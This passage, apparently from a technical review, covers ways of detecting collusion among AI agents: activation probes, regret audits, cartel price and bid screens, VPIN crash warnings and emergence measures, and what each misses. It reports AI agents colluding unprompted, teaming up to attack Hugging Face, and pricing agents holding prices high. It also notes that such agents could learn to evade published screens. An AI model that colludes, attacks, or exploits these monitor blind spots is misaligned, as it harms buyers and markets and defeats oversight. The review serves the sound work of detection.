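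A probe trained the same way as those of Rose and colleagues did not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Another published detector, AcMAS, raises an alarm when an agent's internal state drifts from that of normal agents. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt it and found it flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

They then trained a stronger probe, with refusers and several other honest look-alikes among its negative examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, and before the vote it caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. But when the researchers deleted the instruction and the private messages from the model's input and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In a second task and with two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. The deletion gives the probe an unfamiliar kind of input, which may explain part of the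 drop. But the probe also flagged 59% of the groups whose colluders neither made a private deal nor voted for the target, which suggests that it was partly detecting the instruction to collude rather than collusive behaviour.

Mohsin and Rahman tested whether the activations contain the decision itself by giving agents identical instructions and letting them choose whether to join the scheme. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained only on such choices cannot rely on the instructions, because every agent received the same ones. After the deletion, it separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the stronger probe.

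That is evidence of a real signal, but the detector works poorly as an alarm. The best version, which was also trained on honest groups, caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its worst false alarms came from agents that had coordinated in private for honest reasons, and training it on more agents that had joined a scheme did not improve it.

Probes can still be useful despite this critique, because an operator may not know that an agent has received a harmful instruction, for instance if an attacker slipped it into a document. The stronger probe usually raised the alarm in the same round the instruction arrived. It also worked when the researchers trained the collusive goal into the model rather than stating it in a prompt. It distinguished these agents from agents trained on honest coordination with an AUROC of 0.995, although an alarm threshold set on other data did not carry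 over. The probe may have detected some other effect of that training. However, the models do seem to use the direction it found. When the researchers erased that direction from colluders' activations as they wrote, the success rate of collusion fell from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random direction had no such effect.

OpenAI's agents teamed up against Hugging Face without being told to, so an operator would also want to know how well probes detect collusion that arises by itself. Rose and colleagues tested their probes on pairs of agents that had to check each other's work, but a software fault kept the agents from sending enough of it for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. The five methods performed poorly, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.73, and three of them did no better than guessing. It is unclear how many of the approvals were collusion, since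 some agents may just have judged badly.

When Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on episodes of unprompted collusion that another team had released, it scored 0.50. A simple word-counting classifier scored 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly.

### What each method needs and what it misses

| Method | What the monitor needs | Collusion it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | A log of every agent's actions | Agreements that never vary, such as a fixed price |
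| Pricing audit | One seller's price probabilities, prices and sales, and a range for its costs | Sellers that act as if their costs were higher |
| Coalition advantage | The reward for every possible choice, and a list of suspects | Coalitions that nobody suspects |
| Replay test | Logged prompts, and the model to replay them on | Codes carried by meaning, and collusion without messages |
| Activation probes | The activations of every agent | Much of the collusion that nobody instructed |

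Collusion through incentives alone is the hardest kind for these methods to detect. The replay test would have no code between agents to find. If the agents had learned to keep prices high through their rewards, a probe that mostly recognises instructions would have little to detect. Rose and colleagues require communication for collusion but count watching other agents' past actions as communication, so their definition would cover the sellers in Anthropic's game that matched prices from a public list. It is unclear whether their probes would detect those sellers.

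Regret is better suited to this case because it does not depend on how the agents came to cooperate. Two sellers paid on their combined profit would keep their prices above the level that is best for each alone, and the audit would detect the forgone profit even if they never communicated. But the audit would work only if the sellers kept the required logs and the regulator knew their costs fairly precisely. Without such logs, an outside authority has to screen the prices themselves instead. Costs are easier to learn where sellers enter them into a platform's pricing software. Hartline and colleagues suggest that a regulator could then require prices to be competitive for the costs the sellers reported.

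## The case for watching market outcomes

An authority that lacks the logs for a regret audit can still see what customers pay. Supporters of market indicators think it should watch prices anyway, because high prices harm buyers whether the sellers agreed on them, coordinated through an invented code or reached them by trial and error. The indicators include prices, profit margins and order flow (the stream of buy and sell orders in a market), and an authority can use them without knowing what the agents are or what they intend.

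With language models, intentions are a poor guide to market outcomes. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, studied nine models as sellers and concluded that reading their written reasoning is not enough to detect collusion. Checking the model and its instructions is not enough either. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that practical details, such as how a seller receives its market history, also help determine whether prices end up high.

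### Prices that barely move

Competition authorities use statistical checks called screens to pick out markets worth investigating. The variance screen flags markets where prices are unusually steady. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues derived it in *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (2005) by comparing the price of perch before and after the collapse of a conspiracy to rig bids for frozen fish sold to the US military.

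| Frozen perch, dollars per pound | During the conspiracy | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | 3.54 | 2.97 |
| Standard deviation of the price | 0.078 | 0.283 |
| Coefficient of variation of the price | 0.022 | 0.095 |
| Coefficient of variation of the cost | 0.158 | 0.224 |

During the conspiracy, the coefficient of variation of the frozen perch price, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, was 0.078/3.54 = 0.022. It rose more than fourfold when the conspiracy ended, while the average price fell by only 16%. Costs also became more variable, but by much less. During the conspiracy, the cost of fresh perch varied about seven times as much as the price of frozen perch, relative to their averages, so the sellers hardly adjusted their prices to their costs.

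Economists have two explanations for this. Changing a joint price takes negotiation, so cartel members tend to leave it alone. They may also pass on only part of each change in cost to avoid making customers suspicious. To apply the screen elsewhere, an analyst would:

1. Collect a series of prices for each seller and estimate any that are missing.
2. Calculate each seller's coefficient of variation.
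3. Look for groups of close competitors that combine low variation with high average prices.
4. Check whether costs, demand or ownership explain the pattern.

The screen needs no cost data until the last step, which is its main advantage over looking for high prices. It can also catch the seller that charges 12 every day, which the mutual-information test misses.

Abrantes-Metz and colleagues tried the screen on prices from 1996 to 2002 at more than 260 petrol stations in and around Louisville, Kentucky, and found no suspicious clusters. The most variable station's coefficient of variation was only about one and a half times that of the least variable, a small difference compared with the one for perch. The researchers acknowledge that the stations may have been competing or that the screen may have missed collusion. Nobody knew which stations were honest, so the test can't be used to calculate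 the screen's error rates.

A positive result can have innocent causes. Prices may be steady because costs are steady, or because one company owns several stations and sets their prices centrally. High prices can also have innocent causes. When the US Federal Trade Commission monitored petrol prices, the anomalies it found either were short-lived or had obvious explanations, such as a broken pipeline. Identical prices have been even less useful as a clue. In the 1970s, a US Department of Justice unit that investigated identical bids for government contracts did not uncover a single conspiracy in six years. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues were themselves unsure whether screening was a good use of investigators' time.

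Screening gave more encouraging results in a later case. *Recent Successes of Screens for Conspiracies and Manipulations* (Abrantes-Metz, 2014) describes how two *Wall Street Journal* articles in 2008 used a screen to report that banks might be holding down LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. Research by Abrantes-Metz soon pointed to possible collusion among the banks, and investigations followed.

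### Bids that bunch together

Screens have had their best published results in tenders, where every bidder submits a price for the same job. In a rigged tender, the firms first choose a winner. The others then submit cover bids, which are meant to lose. These two invented tenders show how this can alter the pattern:

| | Competitive tender | Rigged tender |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | 100, 104, 109, 117 | 120, 127, 128, 129 |
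| Coefficient of variation | 0.068 | 0.032 |
| Gap between the two lowest bids | 4.0% | 5.8% |

The rigged bids vary less overall, but the winning bid is further from the rest because the losers have left a safe margin. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) combines measures of variance, asymmetry and uniformity, using machine learning to weight them.

*Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) used a similar method and correctly classified, on average, at least nine in ten groups of bidders in data from Italy, Japan and Switzerland. This is good performance, but the figure combines missed cartels with false alarms, which an authority would want to know separately.

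A threshold that works in one market may not work in another. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (2025) found that bid rigging changed the pattern of bids similarly in 12 of 13 markets, all except a milk market. However, the normal level of each bid statistic varied between markets, even within a country. Honest outsiders who bid in the same tender also made the cartel harder to detect. Both problems would probably affect markets of AI agents, where there is little record yet of normal behaviour and colluding agents may trade alongside many honest ones.

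### A cartel that passed for competition

From 1999 to 2005, road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino rigged virtually every contract. They had a written agreement of thirteen articles and met every week to choose the winners. Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026), in *Swimming in Dark Water*, estimate that the cartel raised prices by at least 45%, yet standard tests for collusion often failed to detect it.

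Those tests compare bids with costs. Once an analyst has allowed for each firm's likely costs, the bids of honest rivals should be unrelated, and firms with the same costs should bid alike. The Ticino cartel usually gave a contract to a firm that had little other work or was near the site, and that firm was also likely to have the lowest costs. Each of the others calculated a real bid before the cartel met and raised it if it would have undercut the winner. The bids therefore followed costs much as competitive bids would, but were higher.

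Comparing the bids with the engineers' estimates would not have helped detect the cartel. While it operated, bids were close to the estimates or above them. After it collapsed, the lowest bids were about 30 percentage points below them. The engineers had apparently come to treat cartel prices as normal. An authority could make the same mistake with AI sellers that had kept prices high since the market opened, because it would have no competitive period for comparison.

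A 2022 paper on cartel screens by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, discusses the argument that a cartel could be safe from detection only if it did not raise prices at all. In Ticino, a much less costly disguise defeated one kind of screen, but Imhof and colleagues expect that machine learning on the distribution of bids could pick up patterns that cost-based tests miss. The OECD also warns that most screening methods come from published research, so cartels may already be adapting to them; a language-model seller could read the same research.

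Many authorities use screens despite these limits. In a 2016 survey, 15 of 27 competition authorities said they did some screening. Brazil's authority opened its first investigation based on its screening software, Cérebro, in 2018. Authorities use screens partly because fewer cartel members are confessing in return for leniency. Leniency applications fell by 64% worldwide between 2015 and 2020. It is hard to establish how often screens succeed, because many authorities keep them secret so that cartels cannot learn to avoid them.

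### Sellers that learn to charge more

Automated pricing was common before language models. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a 2016 study that found repricing software widespread on Amazon's marketplace, so much of the competition there was already between bots.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues simulated competing sellers that set prices using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps updating an estimate of the long-run profit from each possible price. According to Idowu and colleagues, the sellers systematically learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude. Later studies found that the result depends on how much the algorithms experiment, the market, and whether the sellers use the same algorithm.

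Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer then tested language models as sellers. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they asked whether such agents would reach high prices without being told to collude, and how. Each round, every agent saw the recent price history, including its rivals' prices, and set a price. The sellers' products differed slightly, so a seller that charged more did not lose all its customers. Prices stayed above the competitive level.

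In October 2026, Bichler and colleagues studied the same question in a more competitive market, a Bertrand game like Anthropic's, in which the seller with the lowest price wins every customer. They first tested seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 possible pairings. After 10 million rounds, prices in 25 of the pairings were near the competitive level. The clearest exception was UCB, a simple algorithm that favours options it has not tried often. When two copies of UCB competed, the price settled at 0.93 on a scale from 0 (cost) to 1 (the highest price allowed).

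Whether language models kept prices high in this market depended on how the researchers set them up. Agents like those Fish and colleagues used kept prices high when they played one another. In another version, each agent saw only a summary of past results and assigned probabilities to different prices, which software then used to draw a price for each of the next 25 rounds. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level. This version also costs less to run because it calls the model only once every 25 rounds.

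Mixed pairs sometimes produced a pattern that Bichler and colleagues call anchor-and-harvest. One agent sets a high price, and the other learns to stay just below it and takes the customers. The first agent occasionally cuts its price briefly to win some sales, or goes back to the maximum. Both prices can stay above cost throughout, even though they never settle.

None of these researchers ran a cartel screen on their sellers, but the price patterns suggest how screens would perform. The variance screen could detect two agents that settled on a steady high price if the analyst had a competitive market for comparison. It would probably miss anchor-and-harvest, because the prices keep moving. A screen based on profit margins could detect both patterns, but only if the analyst knew the sellers' costs. The silent sellers in Anthropic's pricing game would raise the same problem.

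Slow learning could also set off a false alarm. In markets where all the standard algorithms learned only from their own profits, prices took a median of about 600,000 rounds to settle near the competitive level. If such sellers changed their prices once a minute, this would take more than a year, and until then a margin screen might flag sellers that would later compete fiercely. During this phase, language models earned more than the slower algorithms, often by undercutting them, so companies would have a reason unrelated to collusion to switch to language models.

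Bichler and colleagues avoid calling their agents' behaviour "collusion" because the word has a specific legal meaning. Supporters of market indicators would say the label doesn't matter, since customers overpay whether or not the behaviour counts as collusion. However, an authority still has to decide whether anyone in a flagged market has broken the law, and a high price that arose from independent learning may not be illegal.

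### The flash crash as a test of early warning

Cartel screens usually need months of data, but a financial market can crash in minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) describes the flash crash of 6 May 2010, in which an automated programme rapidly sold a large quantity of E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Prices recovered about 20 minutes after the fall. The crash has since become the standard test for early-warning systems.

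Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara claimed in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'* (2010) that their measure, VPIN, had risen in the hours and days before the crash. VPIN estimates the risk to market makers, the firms that stand ready to both buy and sell. Market makers lose money when they trade with better-informed traders. If too many orders come from such traders, market makers may withdraw, leaving sellers with nobody to sell to.

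The measure grew out of an older one called PIN, the probability that an order comes from an informed trader:

PIN = αμ / (αμ + 2ε).

Here α is the chance of news in a given period, μ is the rate at which informed orders arrive when there is news, and ε is the rate of uninformed buy orders, which equals the rate of uninformed sell orders. If a fifth of periods have news, informed orders arrive at 50 an hour in those periods, and uninformed buy and sell orders each arrive at 20 an hour in all periods, PIN is 10/(10 + 40) = 0.2.

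These rates are hard to estimate in a fast market. In *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (2012), Easley and colleagues therefore use a shortcut, which is that informed traders all buy on good news and all sell on bad news, so their orders are one-sided. VPIN divides trading into buckets of equal volume V and averages the imbalance over the latest n buckets:

VPIN = (1/n) · Σ |buys − sells| / V.

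In a typical set-up, a bucket holds 40,000 contracts, about a fiftieth of a day's trading. If buyers started the trades for 28,000 of them and sellers for 12,000, the imbalance is 0.4. The trading record does not show which side started a trade, so VPIN estimates this from price changes. The original version counts all the volume traded in a minute as buying if the price rose during that minute and as selling if it fell.

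Easley and colleagues reported that on the day of the crash VPIN entered the top 10% of its historical range at 11:55 a.m. New York time and the top 5% at 1:08 p.m. It reached its highest level ever at 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the crash began. They suggested that regulators could use VPIN to slow or halt trading before a collapse. They disclosed that they had applied for a patent on VPIN and had a financial interest in it.

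### The dispute over VPIN

*VPIN and the Flash Crash* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2011) recalculated VPIN from the full record of E-mini trades and found that it reached its all-time high only after the crash. Just before the crash, VPIN stood at about 0.53, a level it had exceeded on 26 earlier days since January 2008. An alarm set at that level would have gone off about once a month.

They also found that VPIN rises when trading speeds up, whatever the balance between buyers and sellers. Suppose the price is equally likely to rise or fall in any minute, and the minutes within a bucket are equally busy. A bucket that takes 16 minutes to fill then has an average imbalance of 0.20, because many of the rises and falls cancel out. The average is 0.38 for a bucket that fills in four minutes, and the imbalance is always 1 for one that fills within a single minute. Trading volume is easy to observe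 directly, so VPIN is useful only if it adds information beyond volume. Andersen and Bondarenko found that VPIN did not help to predict volatility (the size of price swings) once they allowed for the pace of trading.

In a 2014 rejoinder, also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Easley and colleagues said the critics had attacked a method they did not advocate. They had by then adopted a different way of separating purchases from sales, and they maintained that VPIN had stayed above its 99% level for more than an hour before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, answered that they had tested both versions and found that, an hour before the crash, the old one stood at the 95th percentile of its past readings and the new one only at the 79th.

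The two sides also disagreed about what counts as rare. VPIN produces about 50 readings a day, so the highest 1% of readings can still be spread over many different days. Andersen and Bondarenko counted those days for the newer version.

| Alarm level | Share of readings above it | Share of days with at least one such reading |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 16.2% |
| 95% | 5% | 8.4% |
| 99% | 1% | 3.1% |

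Easley and colleagues gave the 90% level as an example of when a regulator might halt trading. A regulator using that threshold would have halted trading about once every six trading days.

The strongest support for VPIN came from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In *Testing VPIN on Big Data*, Wu, Bethel and colleagues (2014) tested it on 94 futures contracts over five and a half years and reported a false positive rate of 7%. They grouped neighbouring high readings into single events and found an average of fewer than 20 events per contract at the 99% level. They also reported that VPIN gave strong signals for some individual stocks more than an hour before the flash crash.

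The 7% is the share of alarms that were false, not the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless episodes that set off an alarm. The researchers counted an alarm as correct if trading afterwards was more volatile than average, and most periods of above-average volatility are nothing like a crash. They reached 7% by searching through 16,000 combinations of settings, which raised accuracy from 80% to 93% (Wu and colleagues, *A big data approach to analyzing market volatility*, 2013). An operator who chose the settings less carefully could therefore expect more false alarms.

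Andersen and Bondarenko also compared VPIN with the VIX, an index of the volatility that investors expect. At 2 p.m., half an hour before the crash began, the VIX was already near the 99th percentile relative to its average over the past month, while the newer version of VPIN was at about the 80th. They do not propose the VIX as a crash alarm, but any new alarm should at least outperform a publicly available index.

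*How Much Screening Buys a Second* (2026) still describes the question as disputed. VPIN was high but not exceptional before this one crash, which is too little evidence to justify halting a market. Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014) had more modest results with detailed order data. In a simulated market, they found indicators that could reliably signal a flash crash about one minute ahead, and real order data supported their findings. A minute may be enough time to trigger an automatic halt, but it is hardly enough for a person to decide on one.

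### Agents that react alike

The trading algorithms of 2010 were much simpler than today's agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) warns that a similar crash could begin in a market where AI agents trade with one another and spread to the wider economy. Agents that run on the same model add to this danger because they tend to make similar choices, as they did in Anthropic's experiments. If many such agents sold at once, they would make the order flow one-sided even without inside information.

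Financial authorities have begun to plan for this. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) examined how AI could threaten the financial system, and the Bank now treats the growing use of AI in financial markets as one of four areas to watch. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body, published a report on monitoring the adoption of AI in finance. In March 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee asked for further work on AI agents in payments and markets, according to the Bank's record of the meeting.

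The Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, set out its methods in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, which had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. The letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), lists a survey of financial firms every two years, meetings with industry, and a consortium that is studying, among other things, how AI could speed up contagion between markets. The Bank is also working with other countries on simulations to find out when AI trading agents would herd, or all move the same way, and so make a shock worse. Breeden wrote that firms did not yet seem to be using advanced AI in a way that endangered the financial system, but that this could change quickly.

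By June, Breeden was more worried. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes a speech in which Breeden warned that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". Breeden added that having a human approve everything an agent does was probably unrealistic. Seers (2026), in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, reported this as a possible change of course, since the Bank had said for years that its existing rules were sufficient.

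A survey every two years can show which firms use AI, but not whether their agents are starting to trade alike. An authority can see a wave of selling in order flow as it happens, but to tell whether the sellers share a model, it would also need to know which model each firm uses. With that information, it could check on ordinary trading days whether firms with the same model tend to buy and sell together.

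## Whether the measures can be computed for large populations

An authority can calculate a variance screen on an ordinary computer, however many sellers there are. Emergence measures become harder to calculate with every added agent and also need more data. Riedl tested groups of ten, whereas about 1,200 agents used the message board behind the Hugging Face attack.

### The limit of about five agents

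For two agents, PID has four terms. Three agents can share information in more ways. For example, an analyst might learn something about tomorrow's price either from agent 1 alone or from agents 2 and 3 together, but not from agent 2 or agent 3 alone. PID needs a separate term for each such case. Each term corresponds to a list of groups, any one of which is enough to supply the information. The list leaves out any group that contains another group on it, because if agent 1 is enough, so is every group that includes agent 1.

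| Agents | Possible groups | PID terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 |
| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 63 | 7,828,352 |

Each extra agent roughly doubles the number of groups, but the number of possible lists of groups grows far faster. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) gives the number of terms in a partial information decomposition (PID) as a Dedekind number minus 2. According to *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (2024), mathematicians had calculated Dedekind numbers only up to the ninth, so the number of terms for ten agents was unknown. A newer formula has made some larger decompositions possible, but it does not reduce the number of terms. Riedl and Rosas recommend an exact PID only for systems of up to about five parts.

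### What pairs and triplets miss

The usual shortcut is to decompose small subsets and combine the results, as Riedl did with pairs. A population of 1,200 agents contains 719,400 pairs and about 287 million triplets. A computer that processed 10,000 subsets a second would finish the pairs in just over a minute and the triplets in eight hours. *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information* (2020) points out that significance tests repeat the calculation many times. With 1,000 shuffled copies of the log, the pairs would take 20 hours and the triplets about 11 months, although many computers could share the work.

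Some patterns do not show up in small subsets. If the four sellers in the odd-or-even example always kept the number of high prices even and otherwise priced at random, any three of their prices would be independent, so checking all six pairs and all four triplets would not reveal the rule.

Riedl's method can also miss synergy that appears in fewer than half of the pairs, because it scores the group by the median over all pairs. Roughly 700 of the 1,200 agents attacked Hugging Face, so pairs of attackers made up only 34% of all pairs. If synergy had appeared only between attackers, the median would still have been the score of an unaffected pair. An analyst could look at the highest scores instead, but some of the 719,400 pairs will score high by chance.

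Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Dark Matter*, generated random systems and found that synergy increasingly dominated as the systems grew. With eight normally distributed variables, they had to draw more than 1,000 systems to find one in which redundancy dominated. They also fitted models with only pairwise interactions to data with more complex patterns. The models reproduced the averages and correlations to within about 1% but consistently underestimated synergy, by a larger amount as the number of variables grew.

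The researchers acknowledge that real populations may be quite different from random ones. Agents that run on the same model probably have more redundancy, given how often Anthropic's agents made identical choices. Still, the result means that an analyst who finds little synergy in pairs cannot assume there is little in the whole population.

### Why short logs exaggerate coordination

Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin in every round and ignore each other. Their mutual information is zero, but in a short log the tosses will rarely look perfectly unrelated, so the estimate usually comes out above zero. It can never come out below zero, so the errors do not cancel over many logs. For unrelated agents, the average error is roughly

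bias ≈ (a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N · ln 2) bits,

where a and b are the numbers of states the two variables can take, and N is the number of rounds. With four states each and 20 rounds, the bias is 9/27.7, or about 0.32 bits.

In Riedl's emergence-capacity test, two agents with two categories each have four joint states now and four in the next round. An analyst of a 20-round game would find roughly 0.2 bits of synergy between agents that ignore each other, even after subtracting what the better-informed agent predicts alone.

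Riedl used binning, which means sorting values into a few categories, and chose two categories to keep this error small. The table shows how many rounds a pair of agents needs before the bias falls to 0.01 bits.

| Categories per agent | Joint states of a pair | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 650 |
| 3 | 9 | 4,600 |
| 4 | 16 | 16,200 |
| 10 | 100 | 707,000 |

Coarse bins can hide patterns in behaviour. If sellers charge 10, 11, 12 or 13, an analyst who records only "low" (10 or 11) and "high" (12 or 13) cannot detect a rule that depends on whether prices are odd or even.

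An analyst can also correct the estimate. Riedl added half an observation to every possible combination of states, so that combinations missing from a short log did not count as impossible. For a pair, this adds 8 imaginary rounds, which is a heavy adjustment to a 20-round game. *Information-theoretic analysis of realistic odor plumes* instead repeats the estimate on smaller parts of the data and extrapolates to an infinitely long record. If 20 rounds give 0.40 bits and 40 rounds give 0.25, the extrapolated value is 0.10. A third option is to subtract the average score of shuffled logs. All these methods reduce the average error, but the estimate from a single short log can still be far off.

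The same bias has the opposite effect on the practical criterion, Ψ, making it too low, because Ψ subtracts one estimate for every agent and each estimate is too high. With two-category data, 1,000 unrelated agents and 20 rounds, Ψ would be about 36 bits too low, although its highest possible value is 1 bit. Reducing this error to below 0.1 bits would take about 7,200 rounds.

A longer log helps only if the agents keep behaving the same way. Suppose two unrelated sellers both charge low prices for the first 500 rounds and high prices for the next 500, because each has learned separately that customers will pay more. The mutual information between their prices is zero within each half but 1 bit over the whole log, and no correction for small samples would remove it. Agents also change when their owners update the model or the instructions. An analyst therefore has to choose between a short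 record with a large bias and a long one that mixes different behaviours. Removing a steady trend, as Riedl did, helps with gradual drift but not with sudden changes.

### O-information and other summaries

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, proposed a much cheaper summary called O-information. It gives only the balance between redundancy and synergy:

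Ω = (n − 2) · H(X) + Σⱼ [ H(Xⱼ) − H(X₋ⱼ) ].

Here n is the number of agents, H(X) is the entropy of their joint actions, H(Xⱼ) is the entropy of agent j's actions, and H(X₋ⱼ) is the joint entropy of the other agents' actions. Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates.

If three agents copy the same coin toss, every entropy in the formula is 1 bit, so Ω = 1 · 1 + 3 · (1 − 1) = +1. In an XOR triple, where the third agent shows whether the first two differ, each agent has an entropy of 1 bit, and any two or all three together have 2 bits, so Ω = 1 · 2 + 3 · (1 − 2) = −1. For two agents, Ω is always zero. The four sellers with an even number of high prices score −2, so O-information detects the rule, which does not show up in any pair or triplet.

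Computing Ω for 1,200 agents requires only 2,401 entropies. But because Ω measures the balance between redundancy and synergy, a population of three agents that copy one another and a separate XOR triple scores zero, the same as six unrelated agents. Riedl and Rosas therefore advise reporting a measure of total dependence alongside Ω. One such measure, S-information, is 6 bits for the mixed population and 0 for the unrelated agents.

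The structure of a group can also determine the sign of Ω. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues prove that Ω cannot be negative if each agent depends directly on at most one other, as in a simple chain of command. An alarm triggered by negative values would therefore never detect such a group, even if its orders were harmful. *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024) describes a version of Ω for time series that removes information the agents share through a common history or input. This could help with sellers that all follow the wholesale price, if the analyst has recorded that price.

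Ω requires few entropies, but estimating them can take a lot of data. The largest ones involve the joint state of nearly the whole population, and 1,000 two-state agents have about 10³⁰¹ possible joint states. Suppose the agents all choose at random for 10,000 rounds. No joint state will appear twice, so each agent's action will appear to follow from everyone else's. Calculating Ω directly from the log gives about +973 bits, when the true value is zero. For ten random agents over the same number of rounds, the error is about −0.2 bits. *Bias in O-Information Estimation* explains that errors in the separate entropies shift the result in opposite directions, and their relative sizes determine whether it is too high or too low.

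Analysts often avoid this problem by assuming that the data follow normal distributions, so they only need to estimate correlations. This makes the calculation possible for hundreds of variables. But any two members of an XOR triple have a correlation of zero, so the method would treat the triple as three unrelated agents. Pigozzi and Levin made this assumption for their networks of 64 units, after transforming the data to fit it better. They also divided each network into two halves and averaged the units within each half, because they could not analyse all 64 units separately.

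Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, offer another summary, the average number of agents that could each supply a given piece of information about a target Y:

r = Σₖ I(Xₖ;Y) / I(X;Y).

The measure is 3 for three copies of the target, 0 for three agents whose combined parity is the target, and 1 if only one agent knows the target. It does not depend on any definition of redundancy. The number of quantities to calculate grows only in proportion to the number of agents, and the researchers consider the method suitable for tens or hundreds of variables. They note that the difficulty of estimating each quantity is a separate matter. The measure's denominator again involves the whole population at once.

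### Other definitions of emergence

Erik Hoel's theory uses effective information, which measures how much a system's current state determines its next one when every current state is equally likely. A system is emergent in this sense if a simplified description has more effective information than the detailed one.

Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. If both choose 1, they do so again in the next round. From any of the other three joint states, they move to one of those three at random. If an experimenter starts the pair in each of the four states equally often, the next state has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the current state still leaves 1.19 bits of uncertainty on average, so the effective information is 0.81 bits. The pair can also be described only by whether both chose 1. That never changes between rounds, so if the experimenter starts the pair in each of these two cases equally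 often, the effective information is 1 bit, which is higher than for the full description.

This calculation needs a table of the probabilities of moving from every joint state to every other. The table has 2ⁿ rows for n two-state agents, or 1,024 rows for ten agents and more than a billion for thirty. A log of 1,000 rounds can fill in at most 1,000 rows, and the operator of a live population cannot put it into every possible state to fill in the rest. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* (2024) derives formulas that avoid the table, but only for systems in which each state is a weighted sum of earlier values plus noise.

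Barnett and Seth proposed dynamical independence, which needs no interventions. A macro variable is dynamically independent if its own past predicts its future as well as the full record of all the agents would. In simplified form, the condition is

I(V′ ; X | V) = 0,

meaning that once V is known, the individual actions add nothing. The ten agents that switch together between 0 and 1 pass this test, although the practical criterion gives them −9. But a single agent that ignores everyone else also passes, so an analyst would have to exclude such trivial cases.

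To find dynamically independent variables, an analyst first has to model how every agent affects every other. For 1,000 agents, even a linear model with a delay of one round has a million coefficients. A computer then searches through combinations of the agents' actions and may settle on one that is not the best.

Machine learning could be used to choose the macro variable. Hoel's theory requires someone to fix the simplified description in advance, whereas two newer methods, NIS and NIS+, learn one by maximising effective information. Riedl and Rosas report that researchers have also trained a network to find a macro variable with a high Ψ. An operator would then not have to guess whether to track average prices, message counts or something else. However, a flexible search can find a high score even in random data, so the operator would have to check the learned variable on new data from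 the same population. The variable might also be hard to interpret, in which case an investigator would learn little from an alarm.

### How modelling choices change the verdict

Under the theory, the analyst chooses the parts, the macro variable, the timescale and the redundancy function. The two agents whose choices alternately differ and match had a Ψ of +1 bit. Small changes to this example show how much each decision matters.

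| Decision | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Two separate agents: +1 | Both agents as one part, because they have the same owner: 0 |
| Macro variable | Whether the choices differ: +1 | Whether both agents chose 1: +0.12 |
| Timescale, if the pattern is differ, differ, match, match | One round ahead: 0 | Two rounds ahead: +1 |

A macro variable can also produce a positive Ψ without any interaction. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) found this in large systems whose parts had no influence on one another. Averaging alone can have this effect. For example, if ten unrelated sellers each set normally distributed prices that have a correlation of 0.9 from one day to the next, the average price carries 1.20 bits of information about the next day's average. The ten individual prices, taken separately, carry a total of 0.61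 bits about it, so Ψ is +0.59. The average counts as emergent under the definition because all ten prices together predict it better than the separate predictions suggest, even though no seller is responding to any other.

The redundancy function matters as soon as an analyst tries to repair Ψ's main weakness. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add back the redundancy that the subtraction counts too often. Their first correction is

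Ψ₁ = Ψ + (n − 1) · Red,

where Red is the information that every agent carries about the future of the macro variable. For the ten agents that switch together, this gives −9 + 9 · 1 = 0. In a simulated flock that circled a steady centre, the correction raised the average score from −1.39 to +0.66. For schools of ten real fish, it raised the score from −0.01 to +0.98. Further corrections soon become expensive. With 1,200 agents, the second needs about 1,200 redundancy calculations, the third about 719,000 and the fourth about 287 million. They can also change the ranking. With one correction, a looser flock scored higher than the rigid one, but with all of them the rigid flock came first.

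Sas and colleagues used MMI to measure redundancy. For the two unrelated agents that act out of habit, with their joint action as the macro variable, Ψ is 0. Under MMI they have 1 bit of redundancy, which the correction adds to Ψ, so the score becomes positive. A function that assigns no redundancy to unrelated agents would leave the score at 0.

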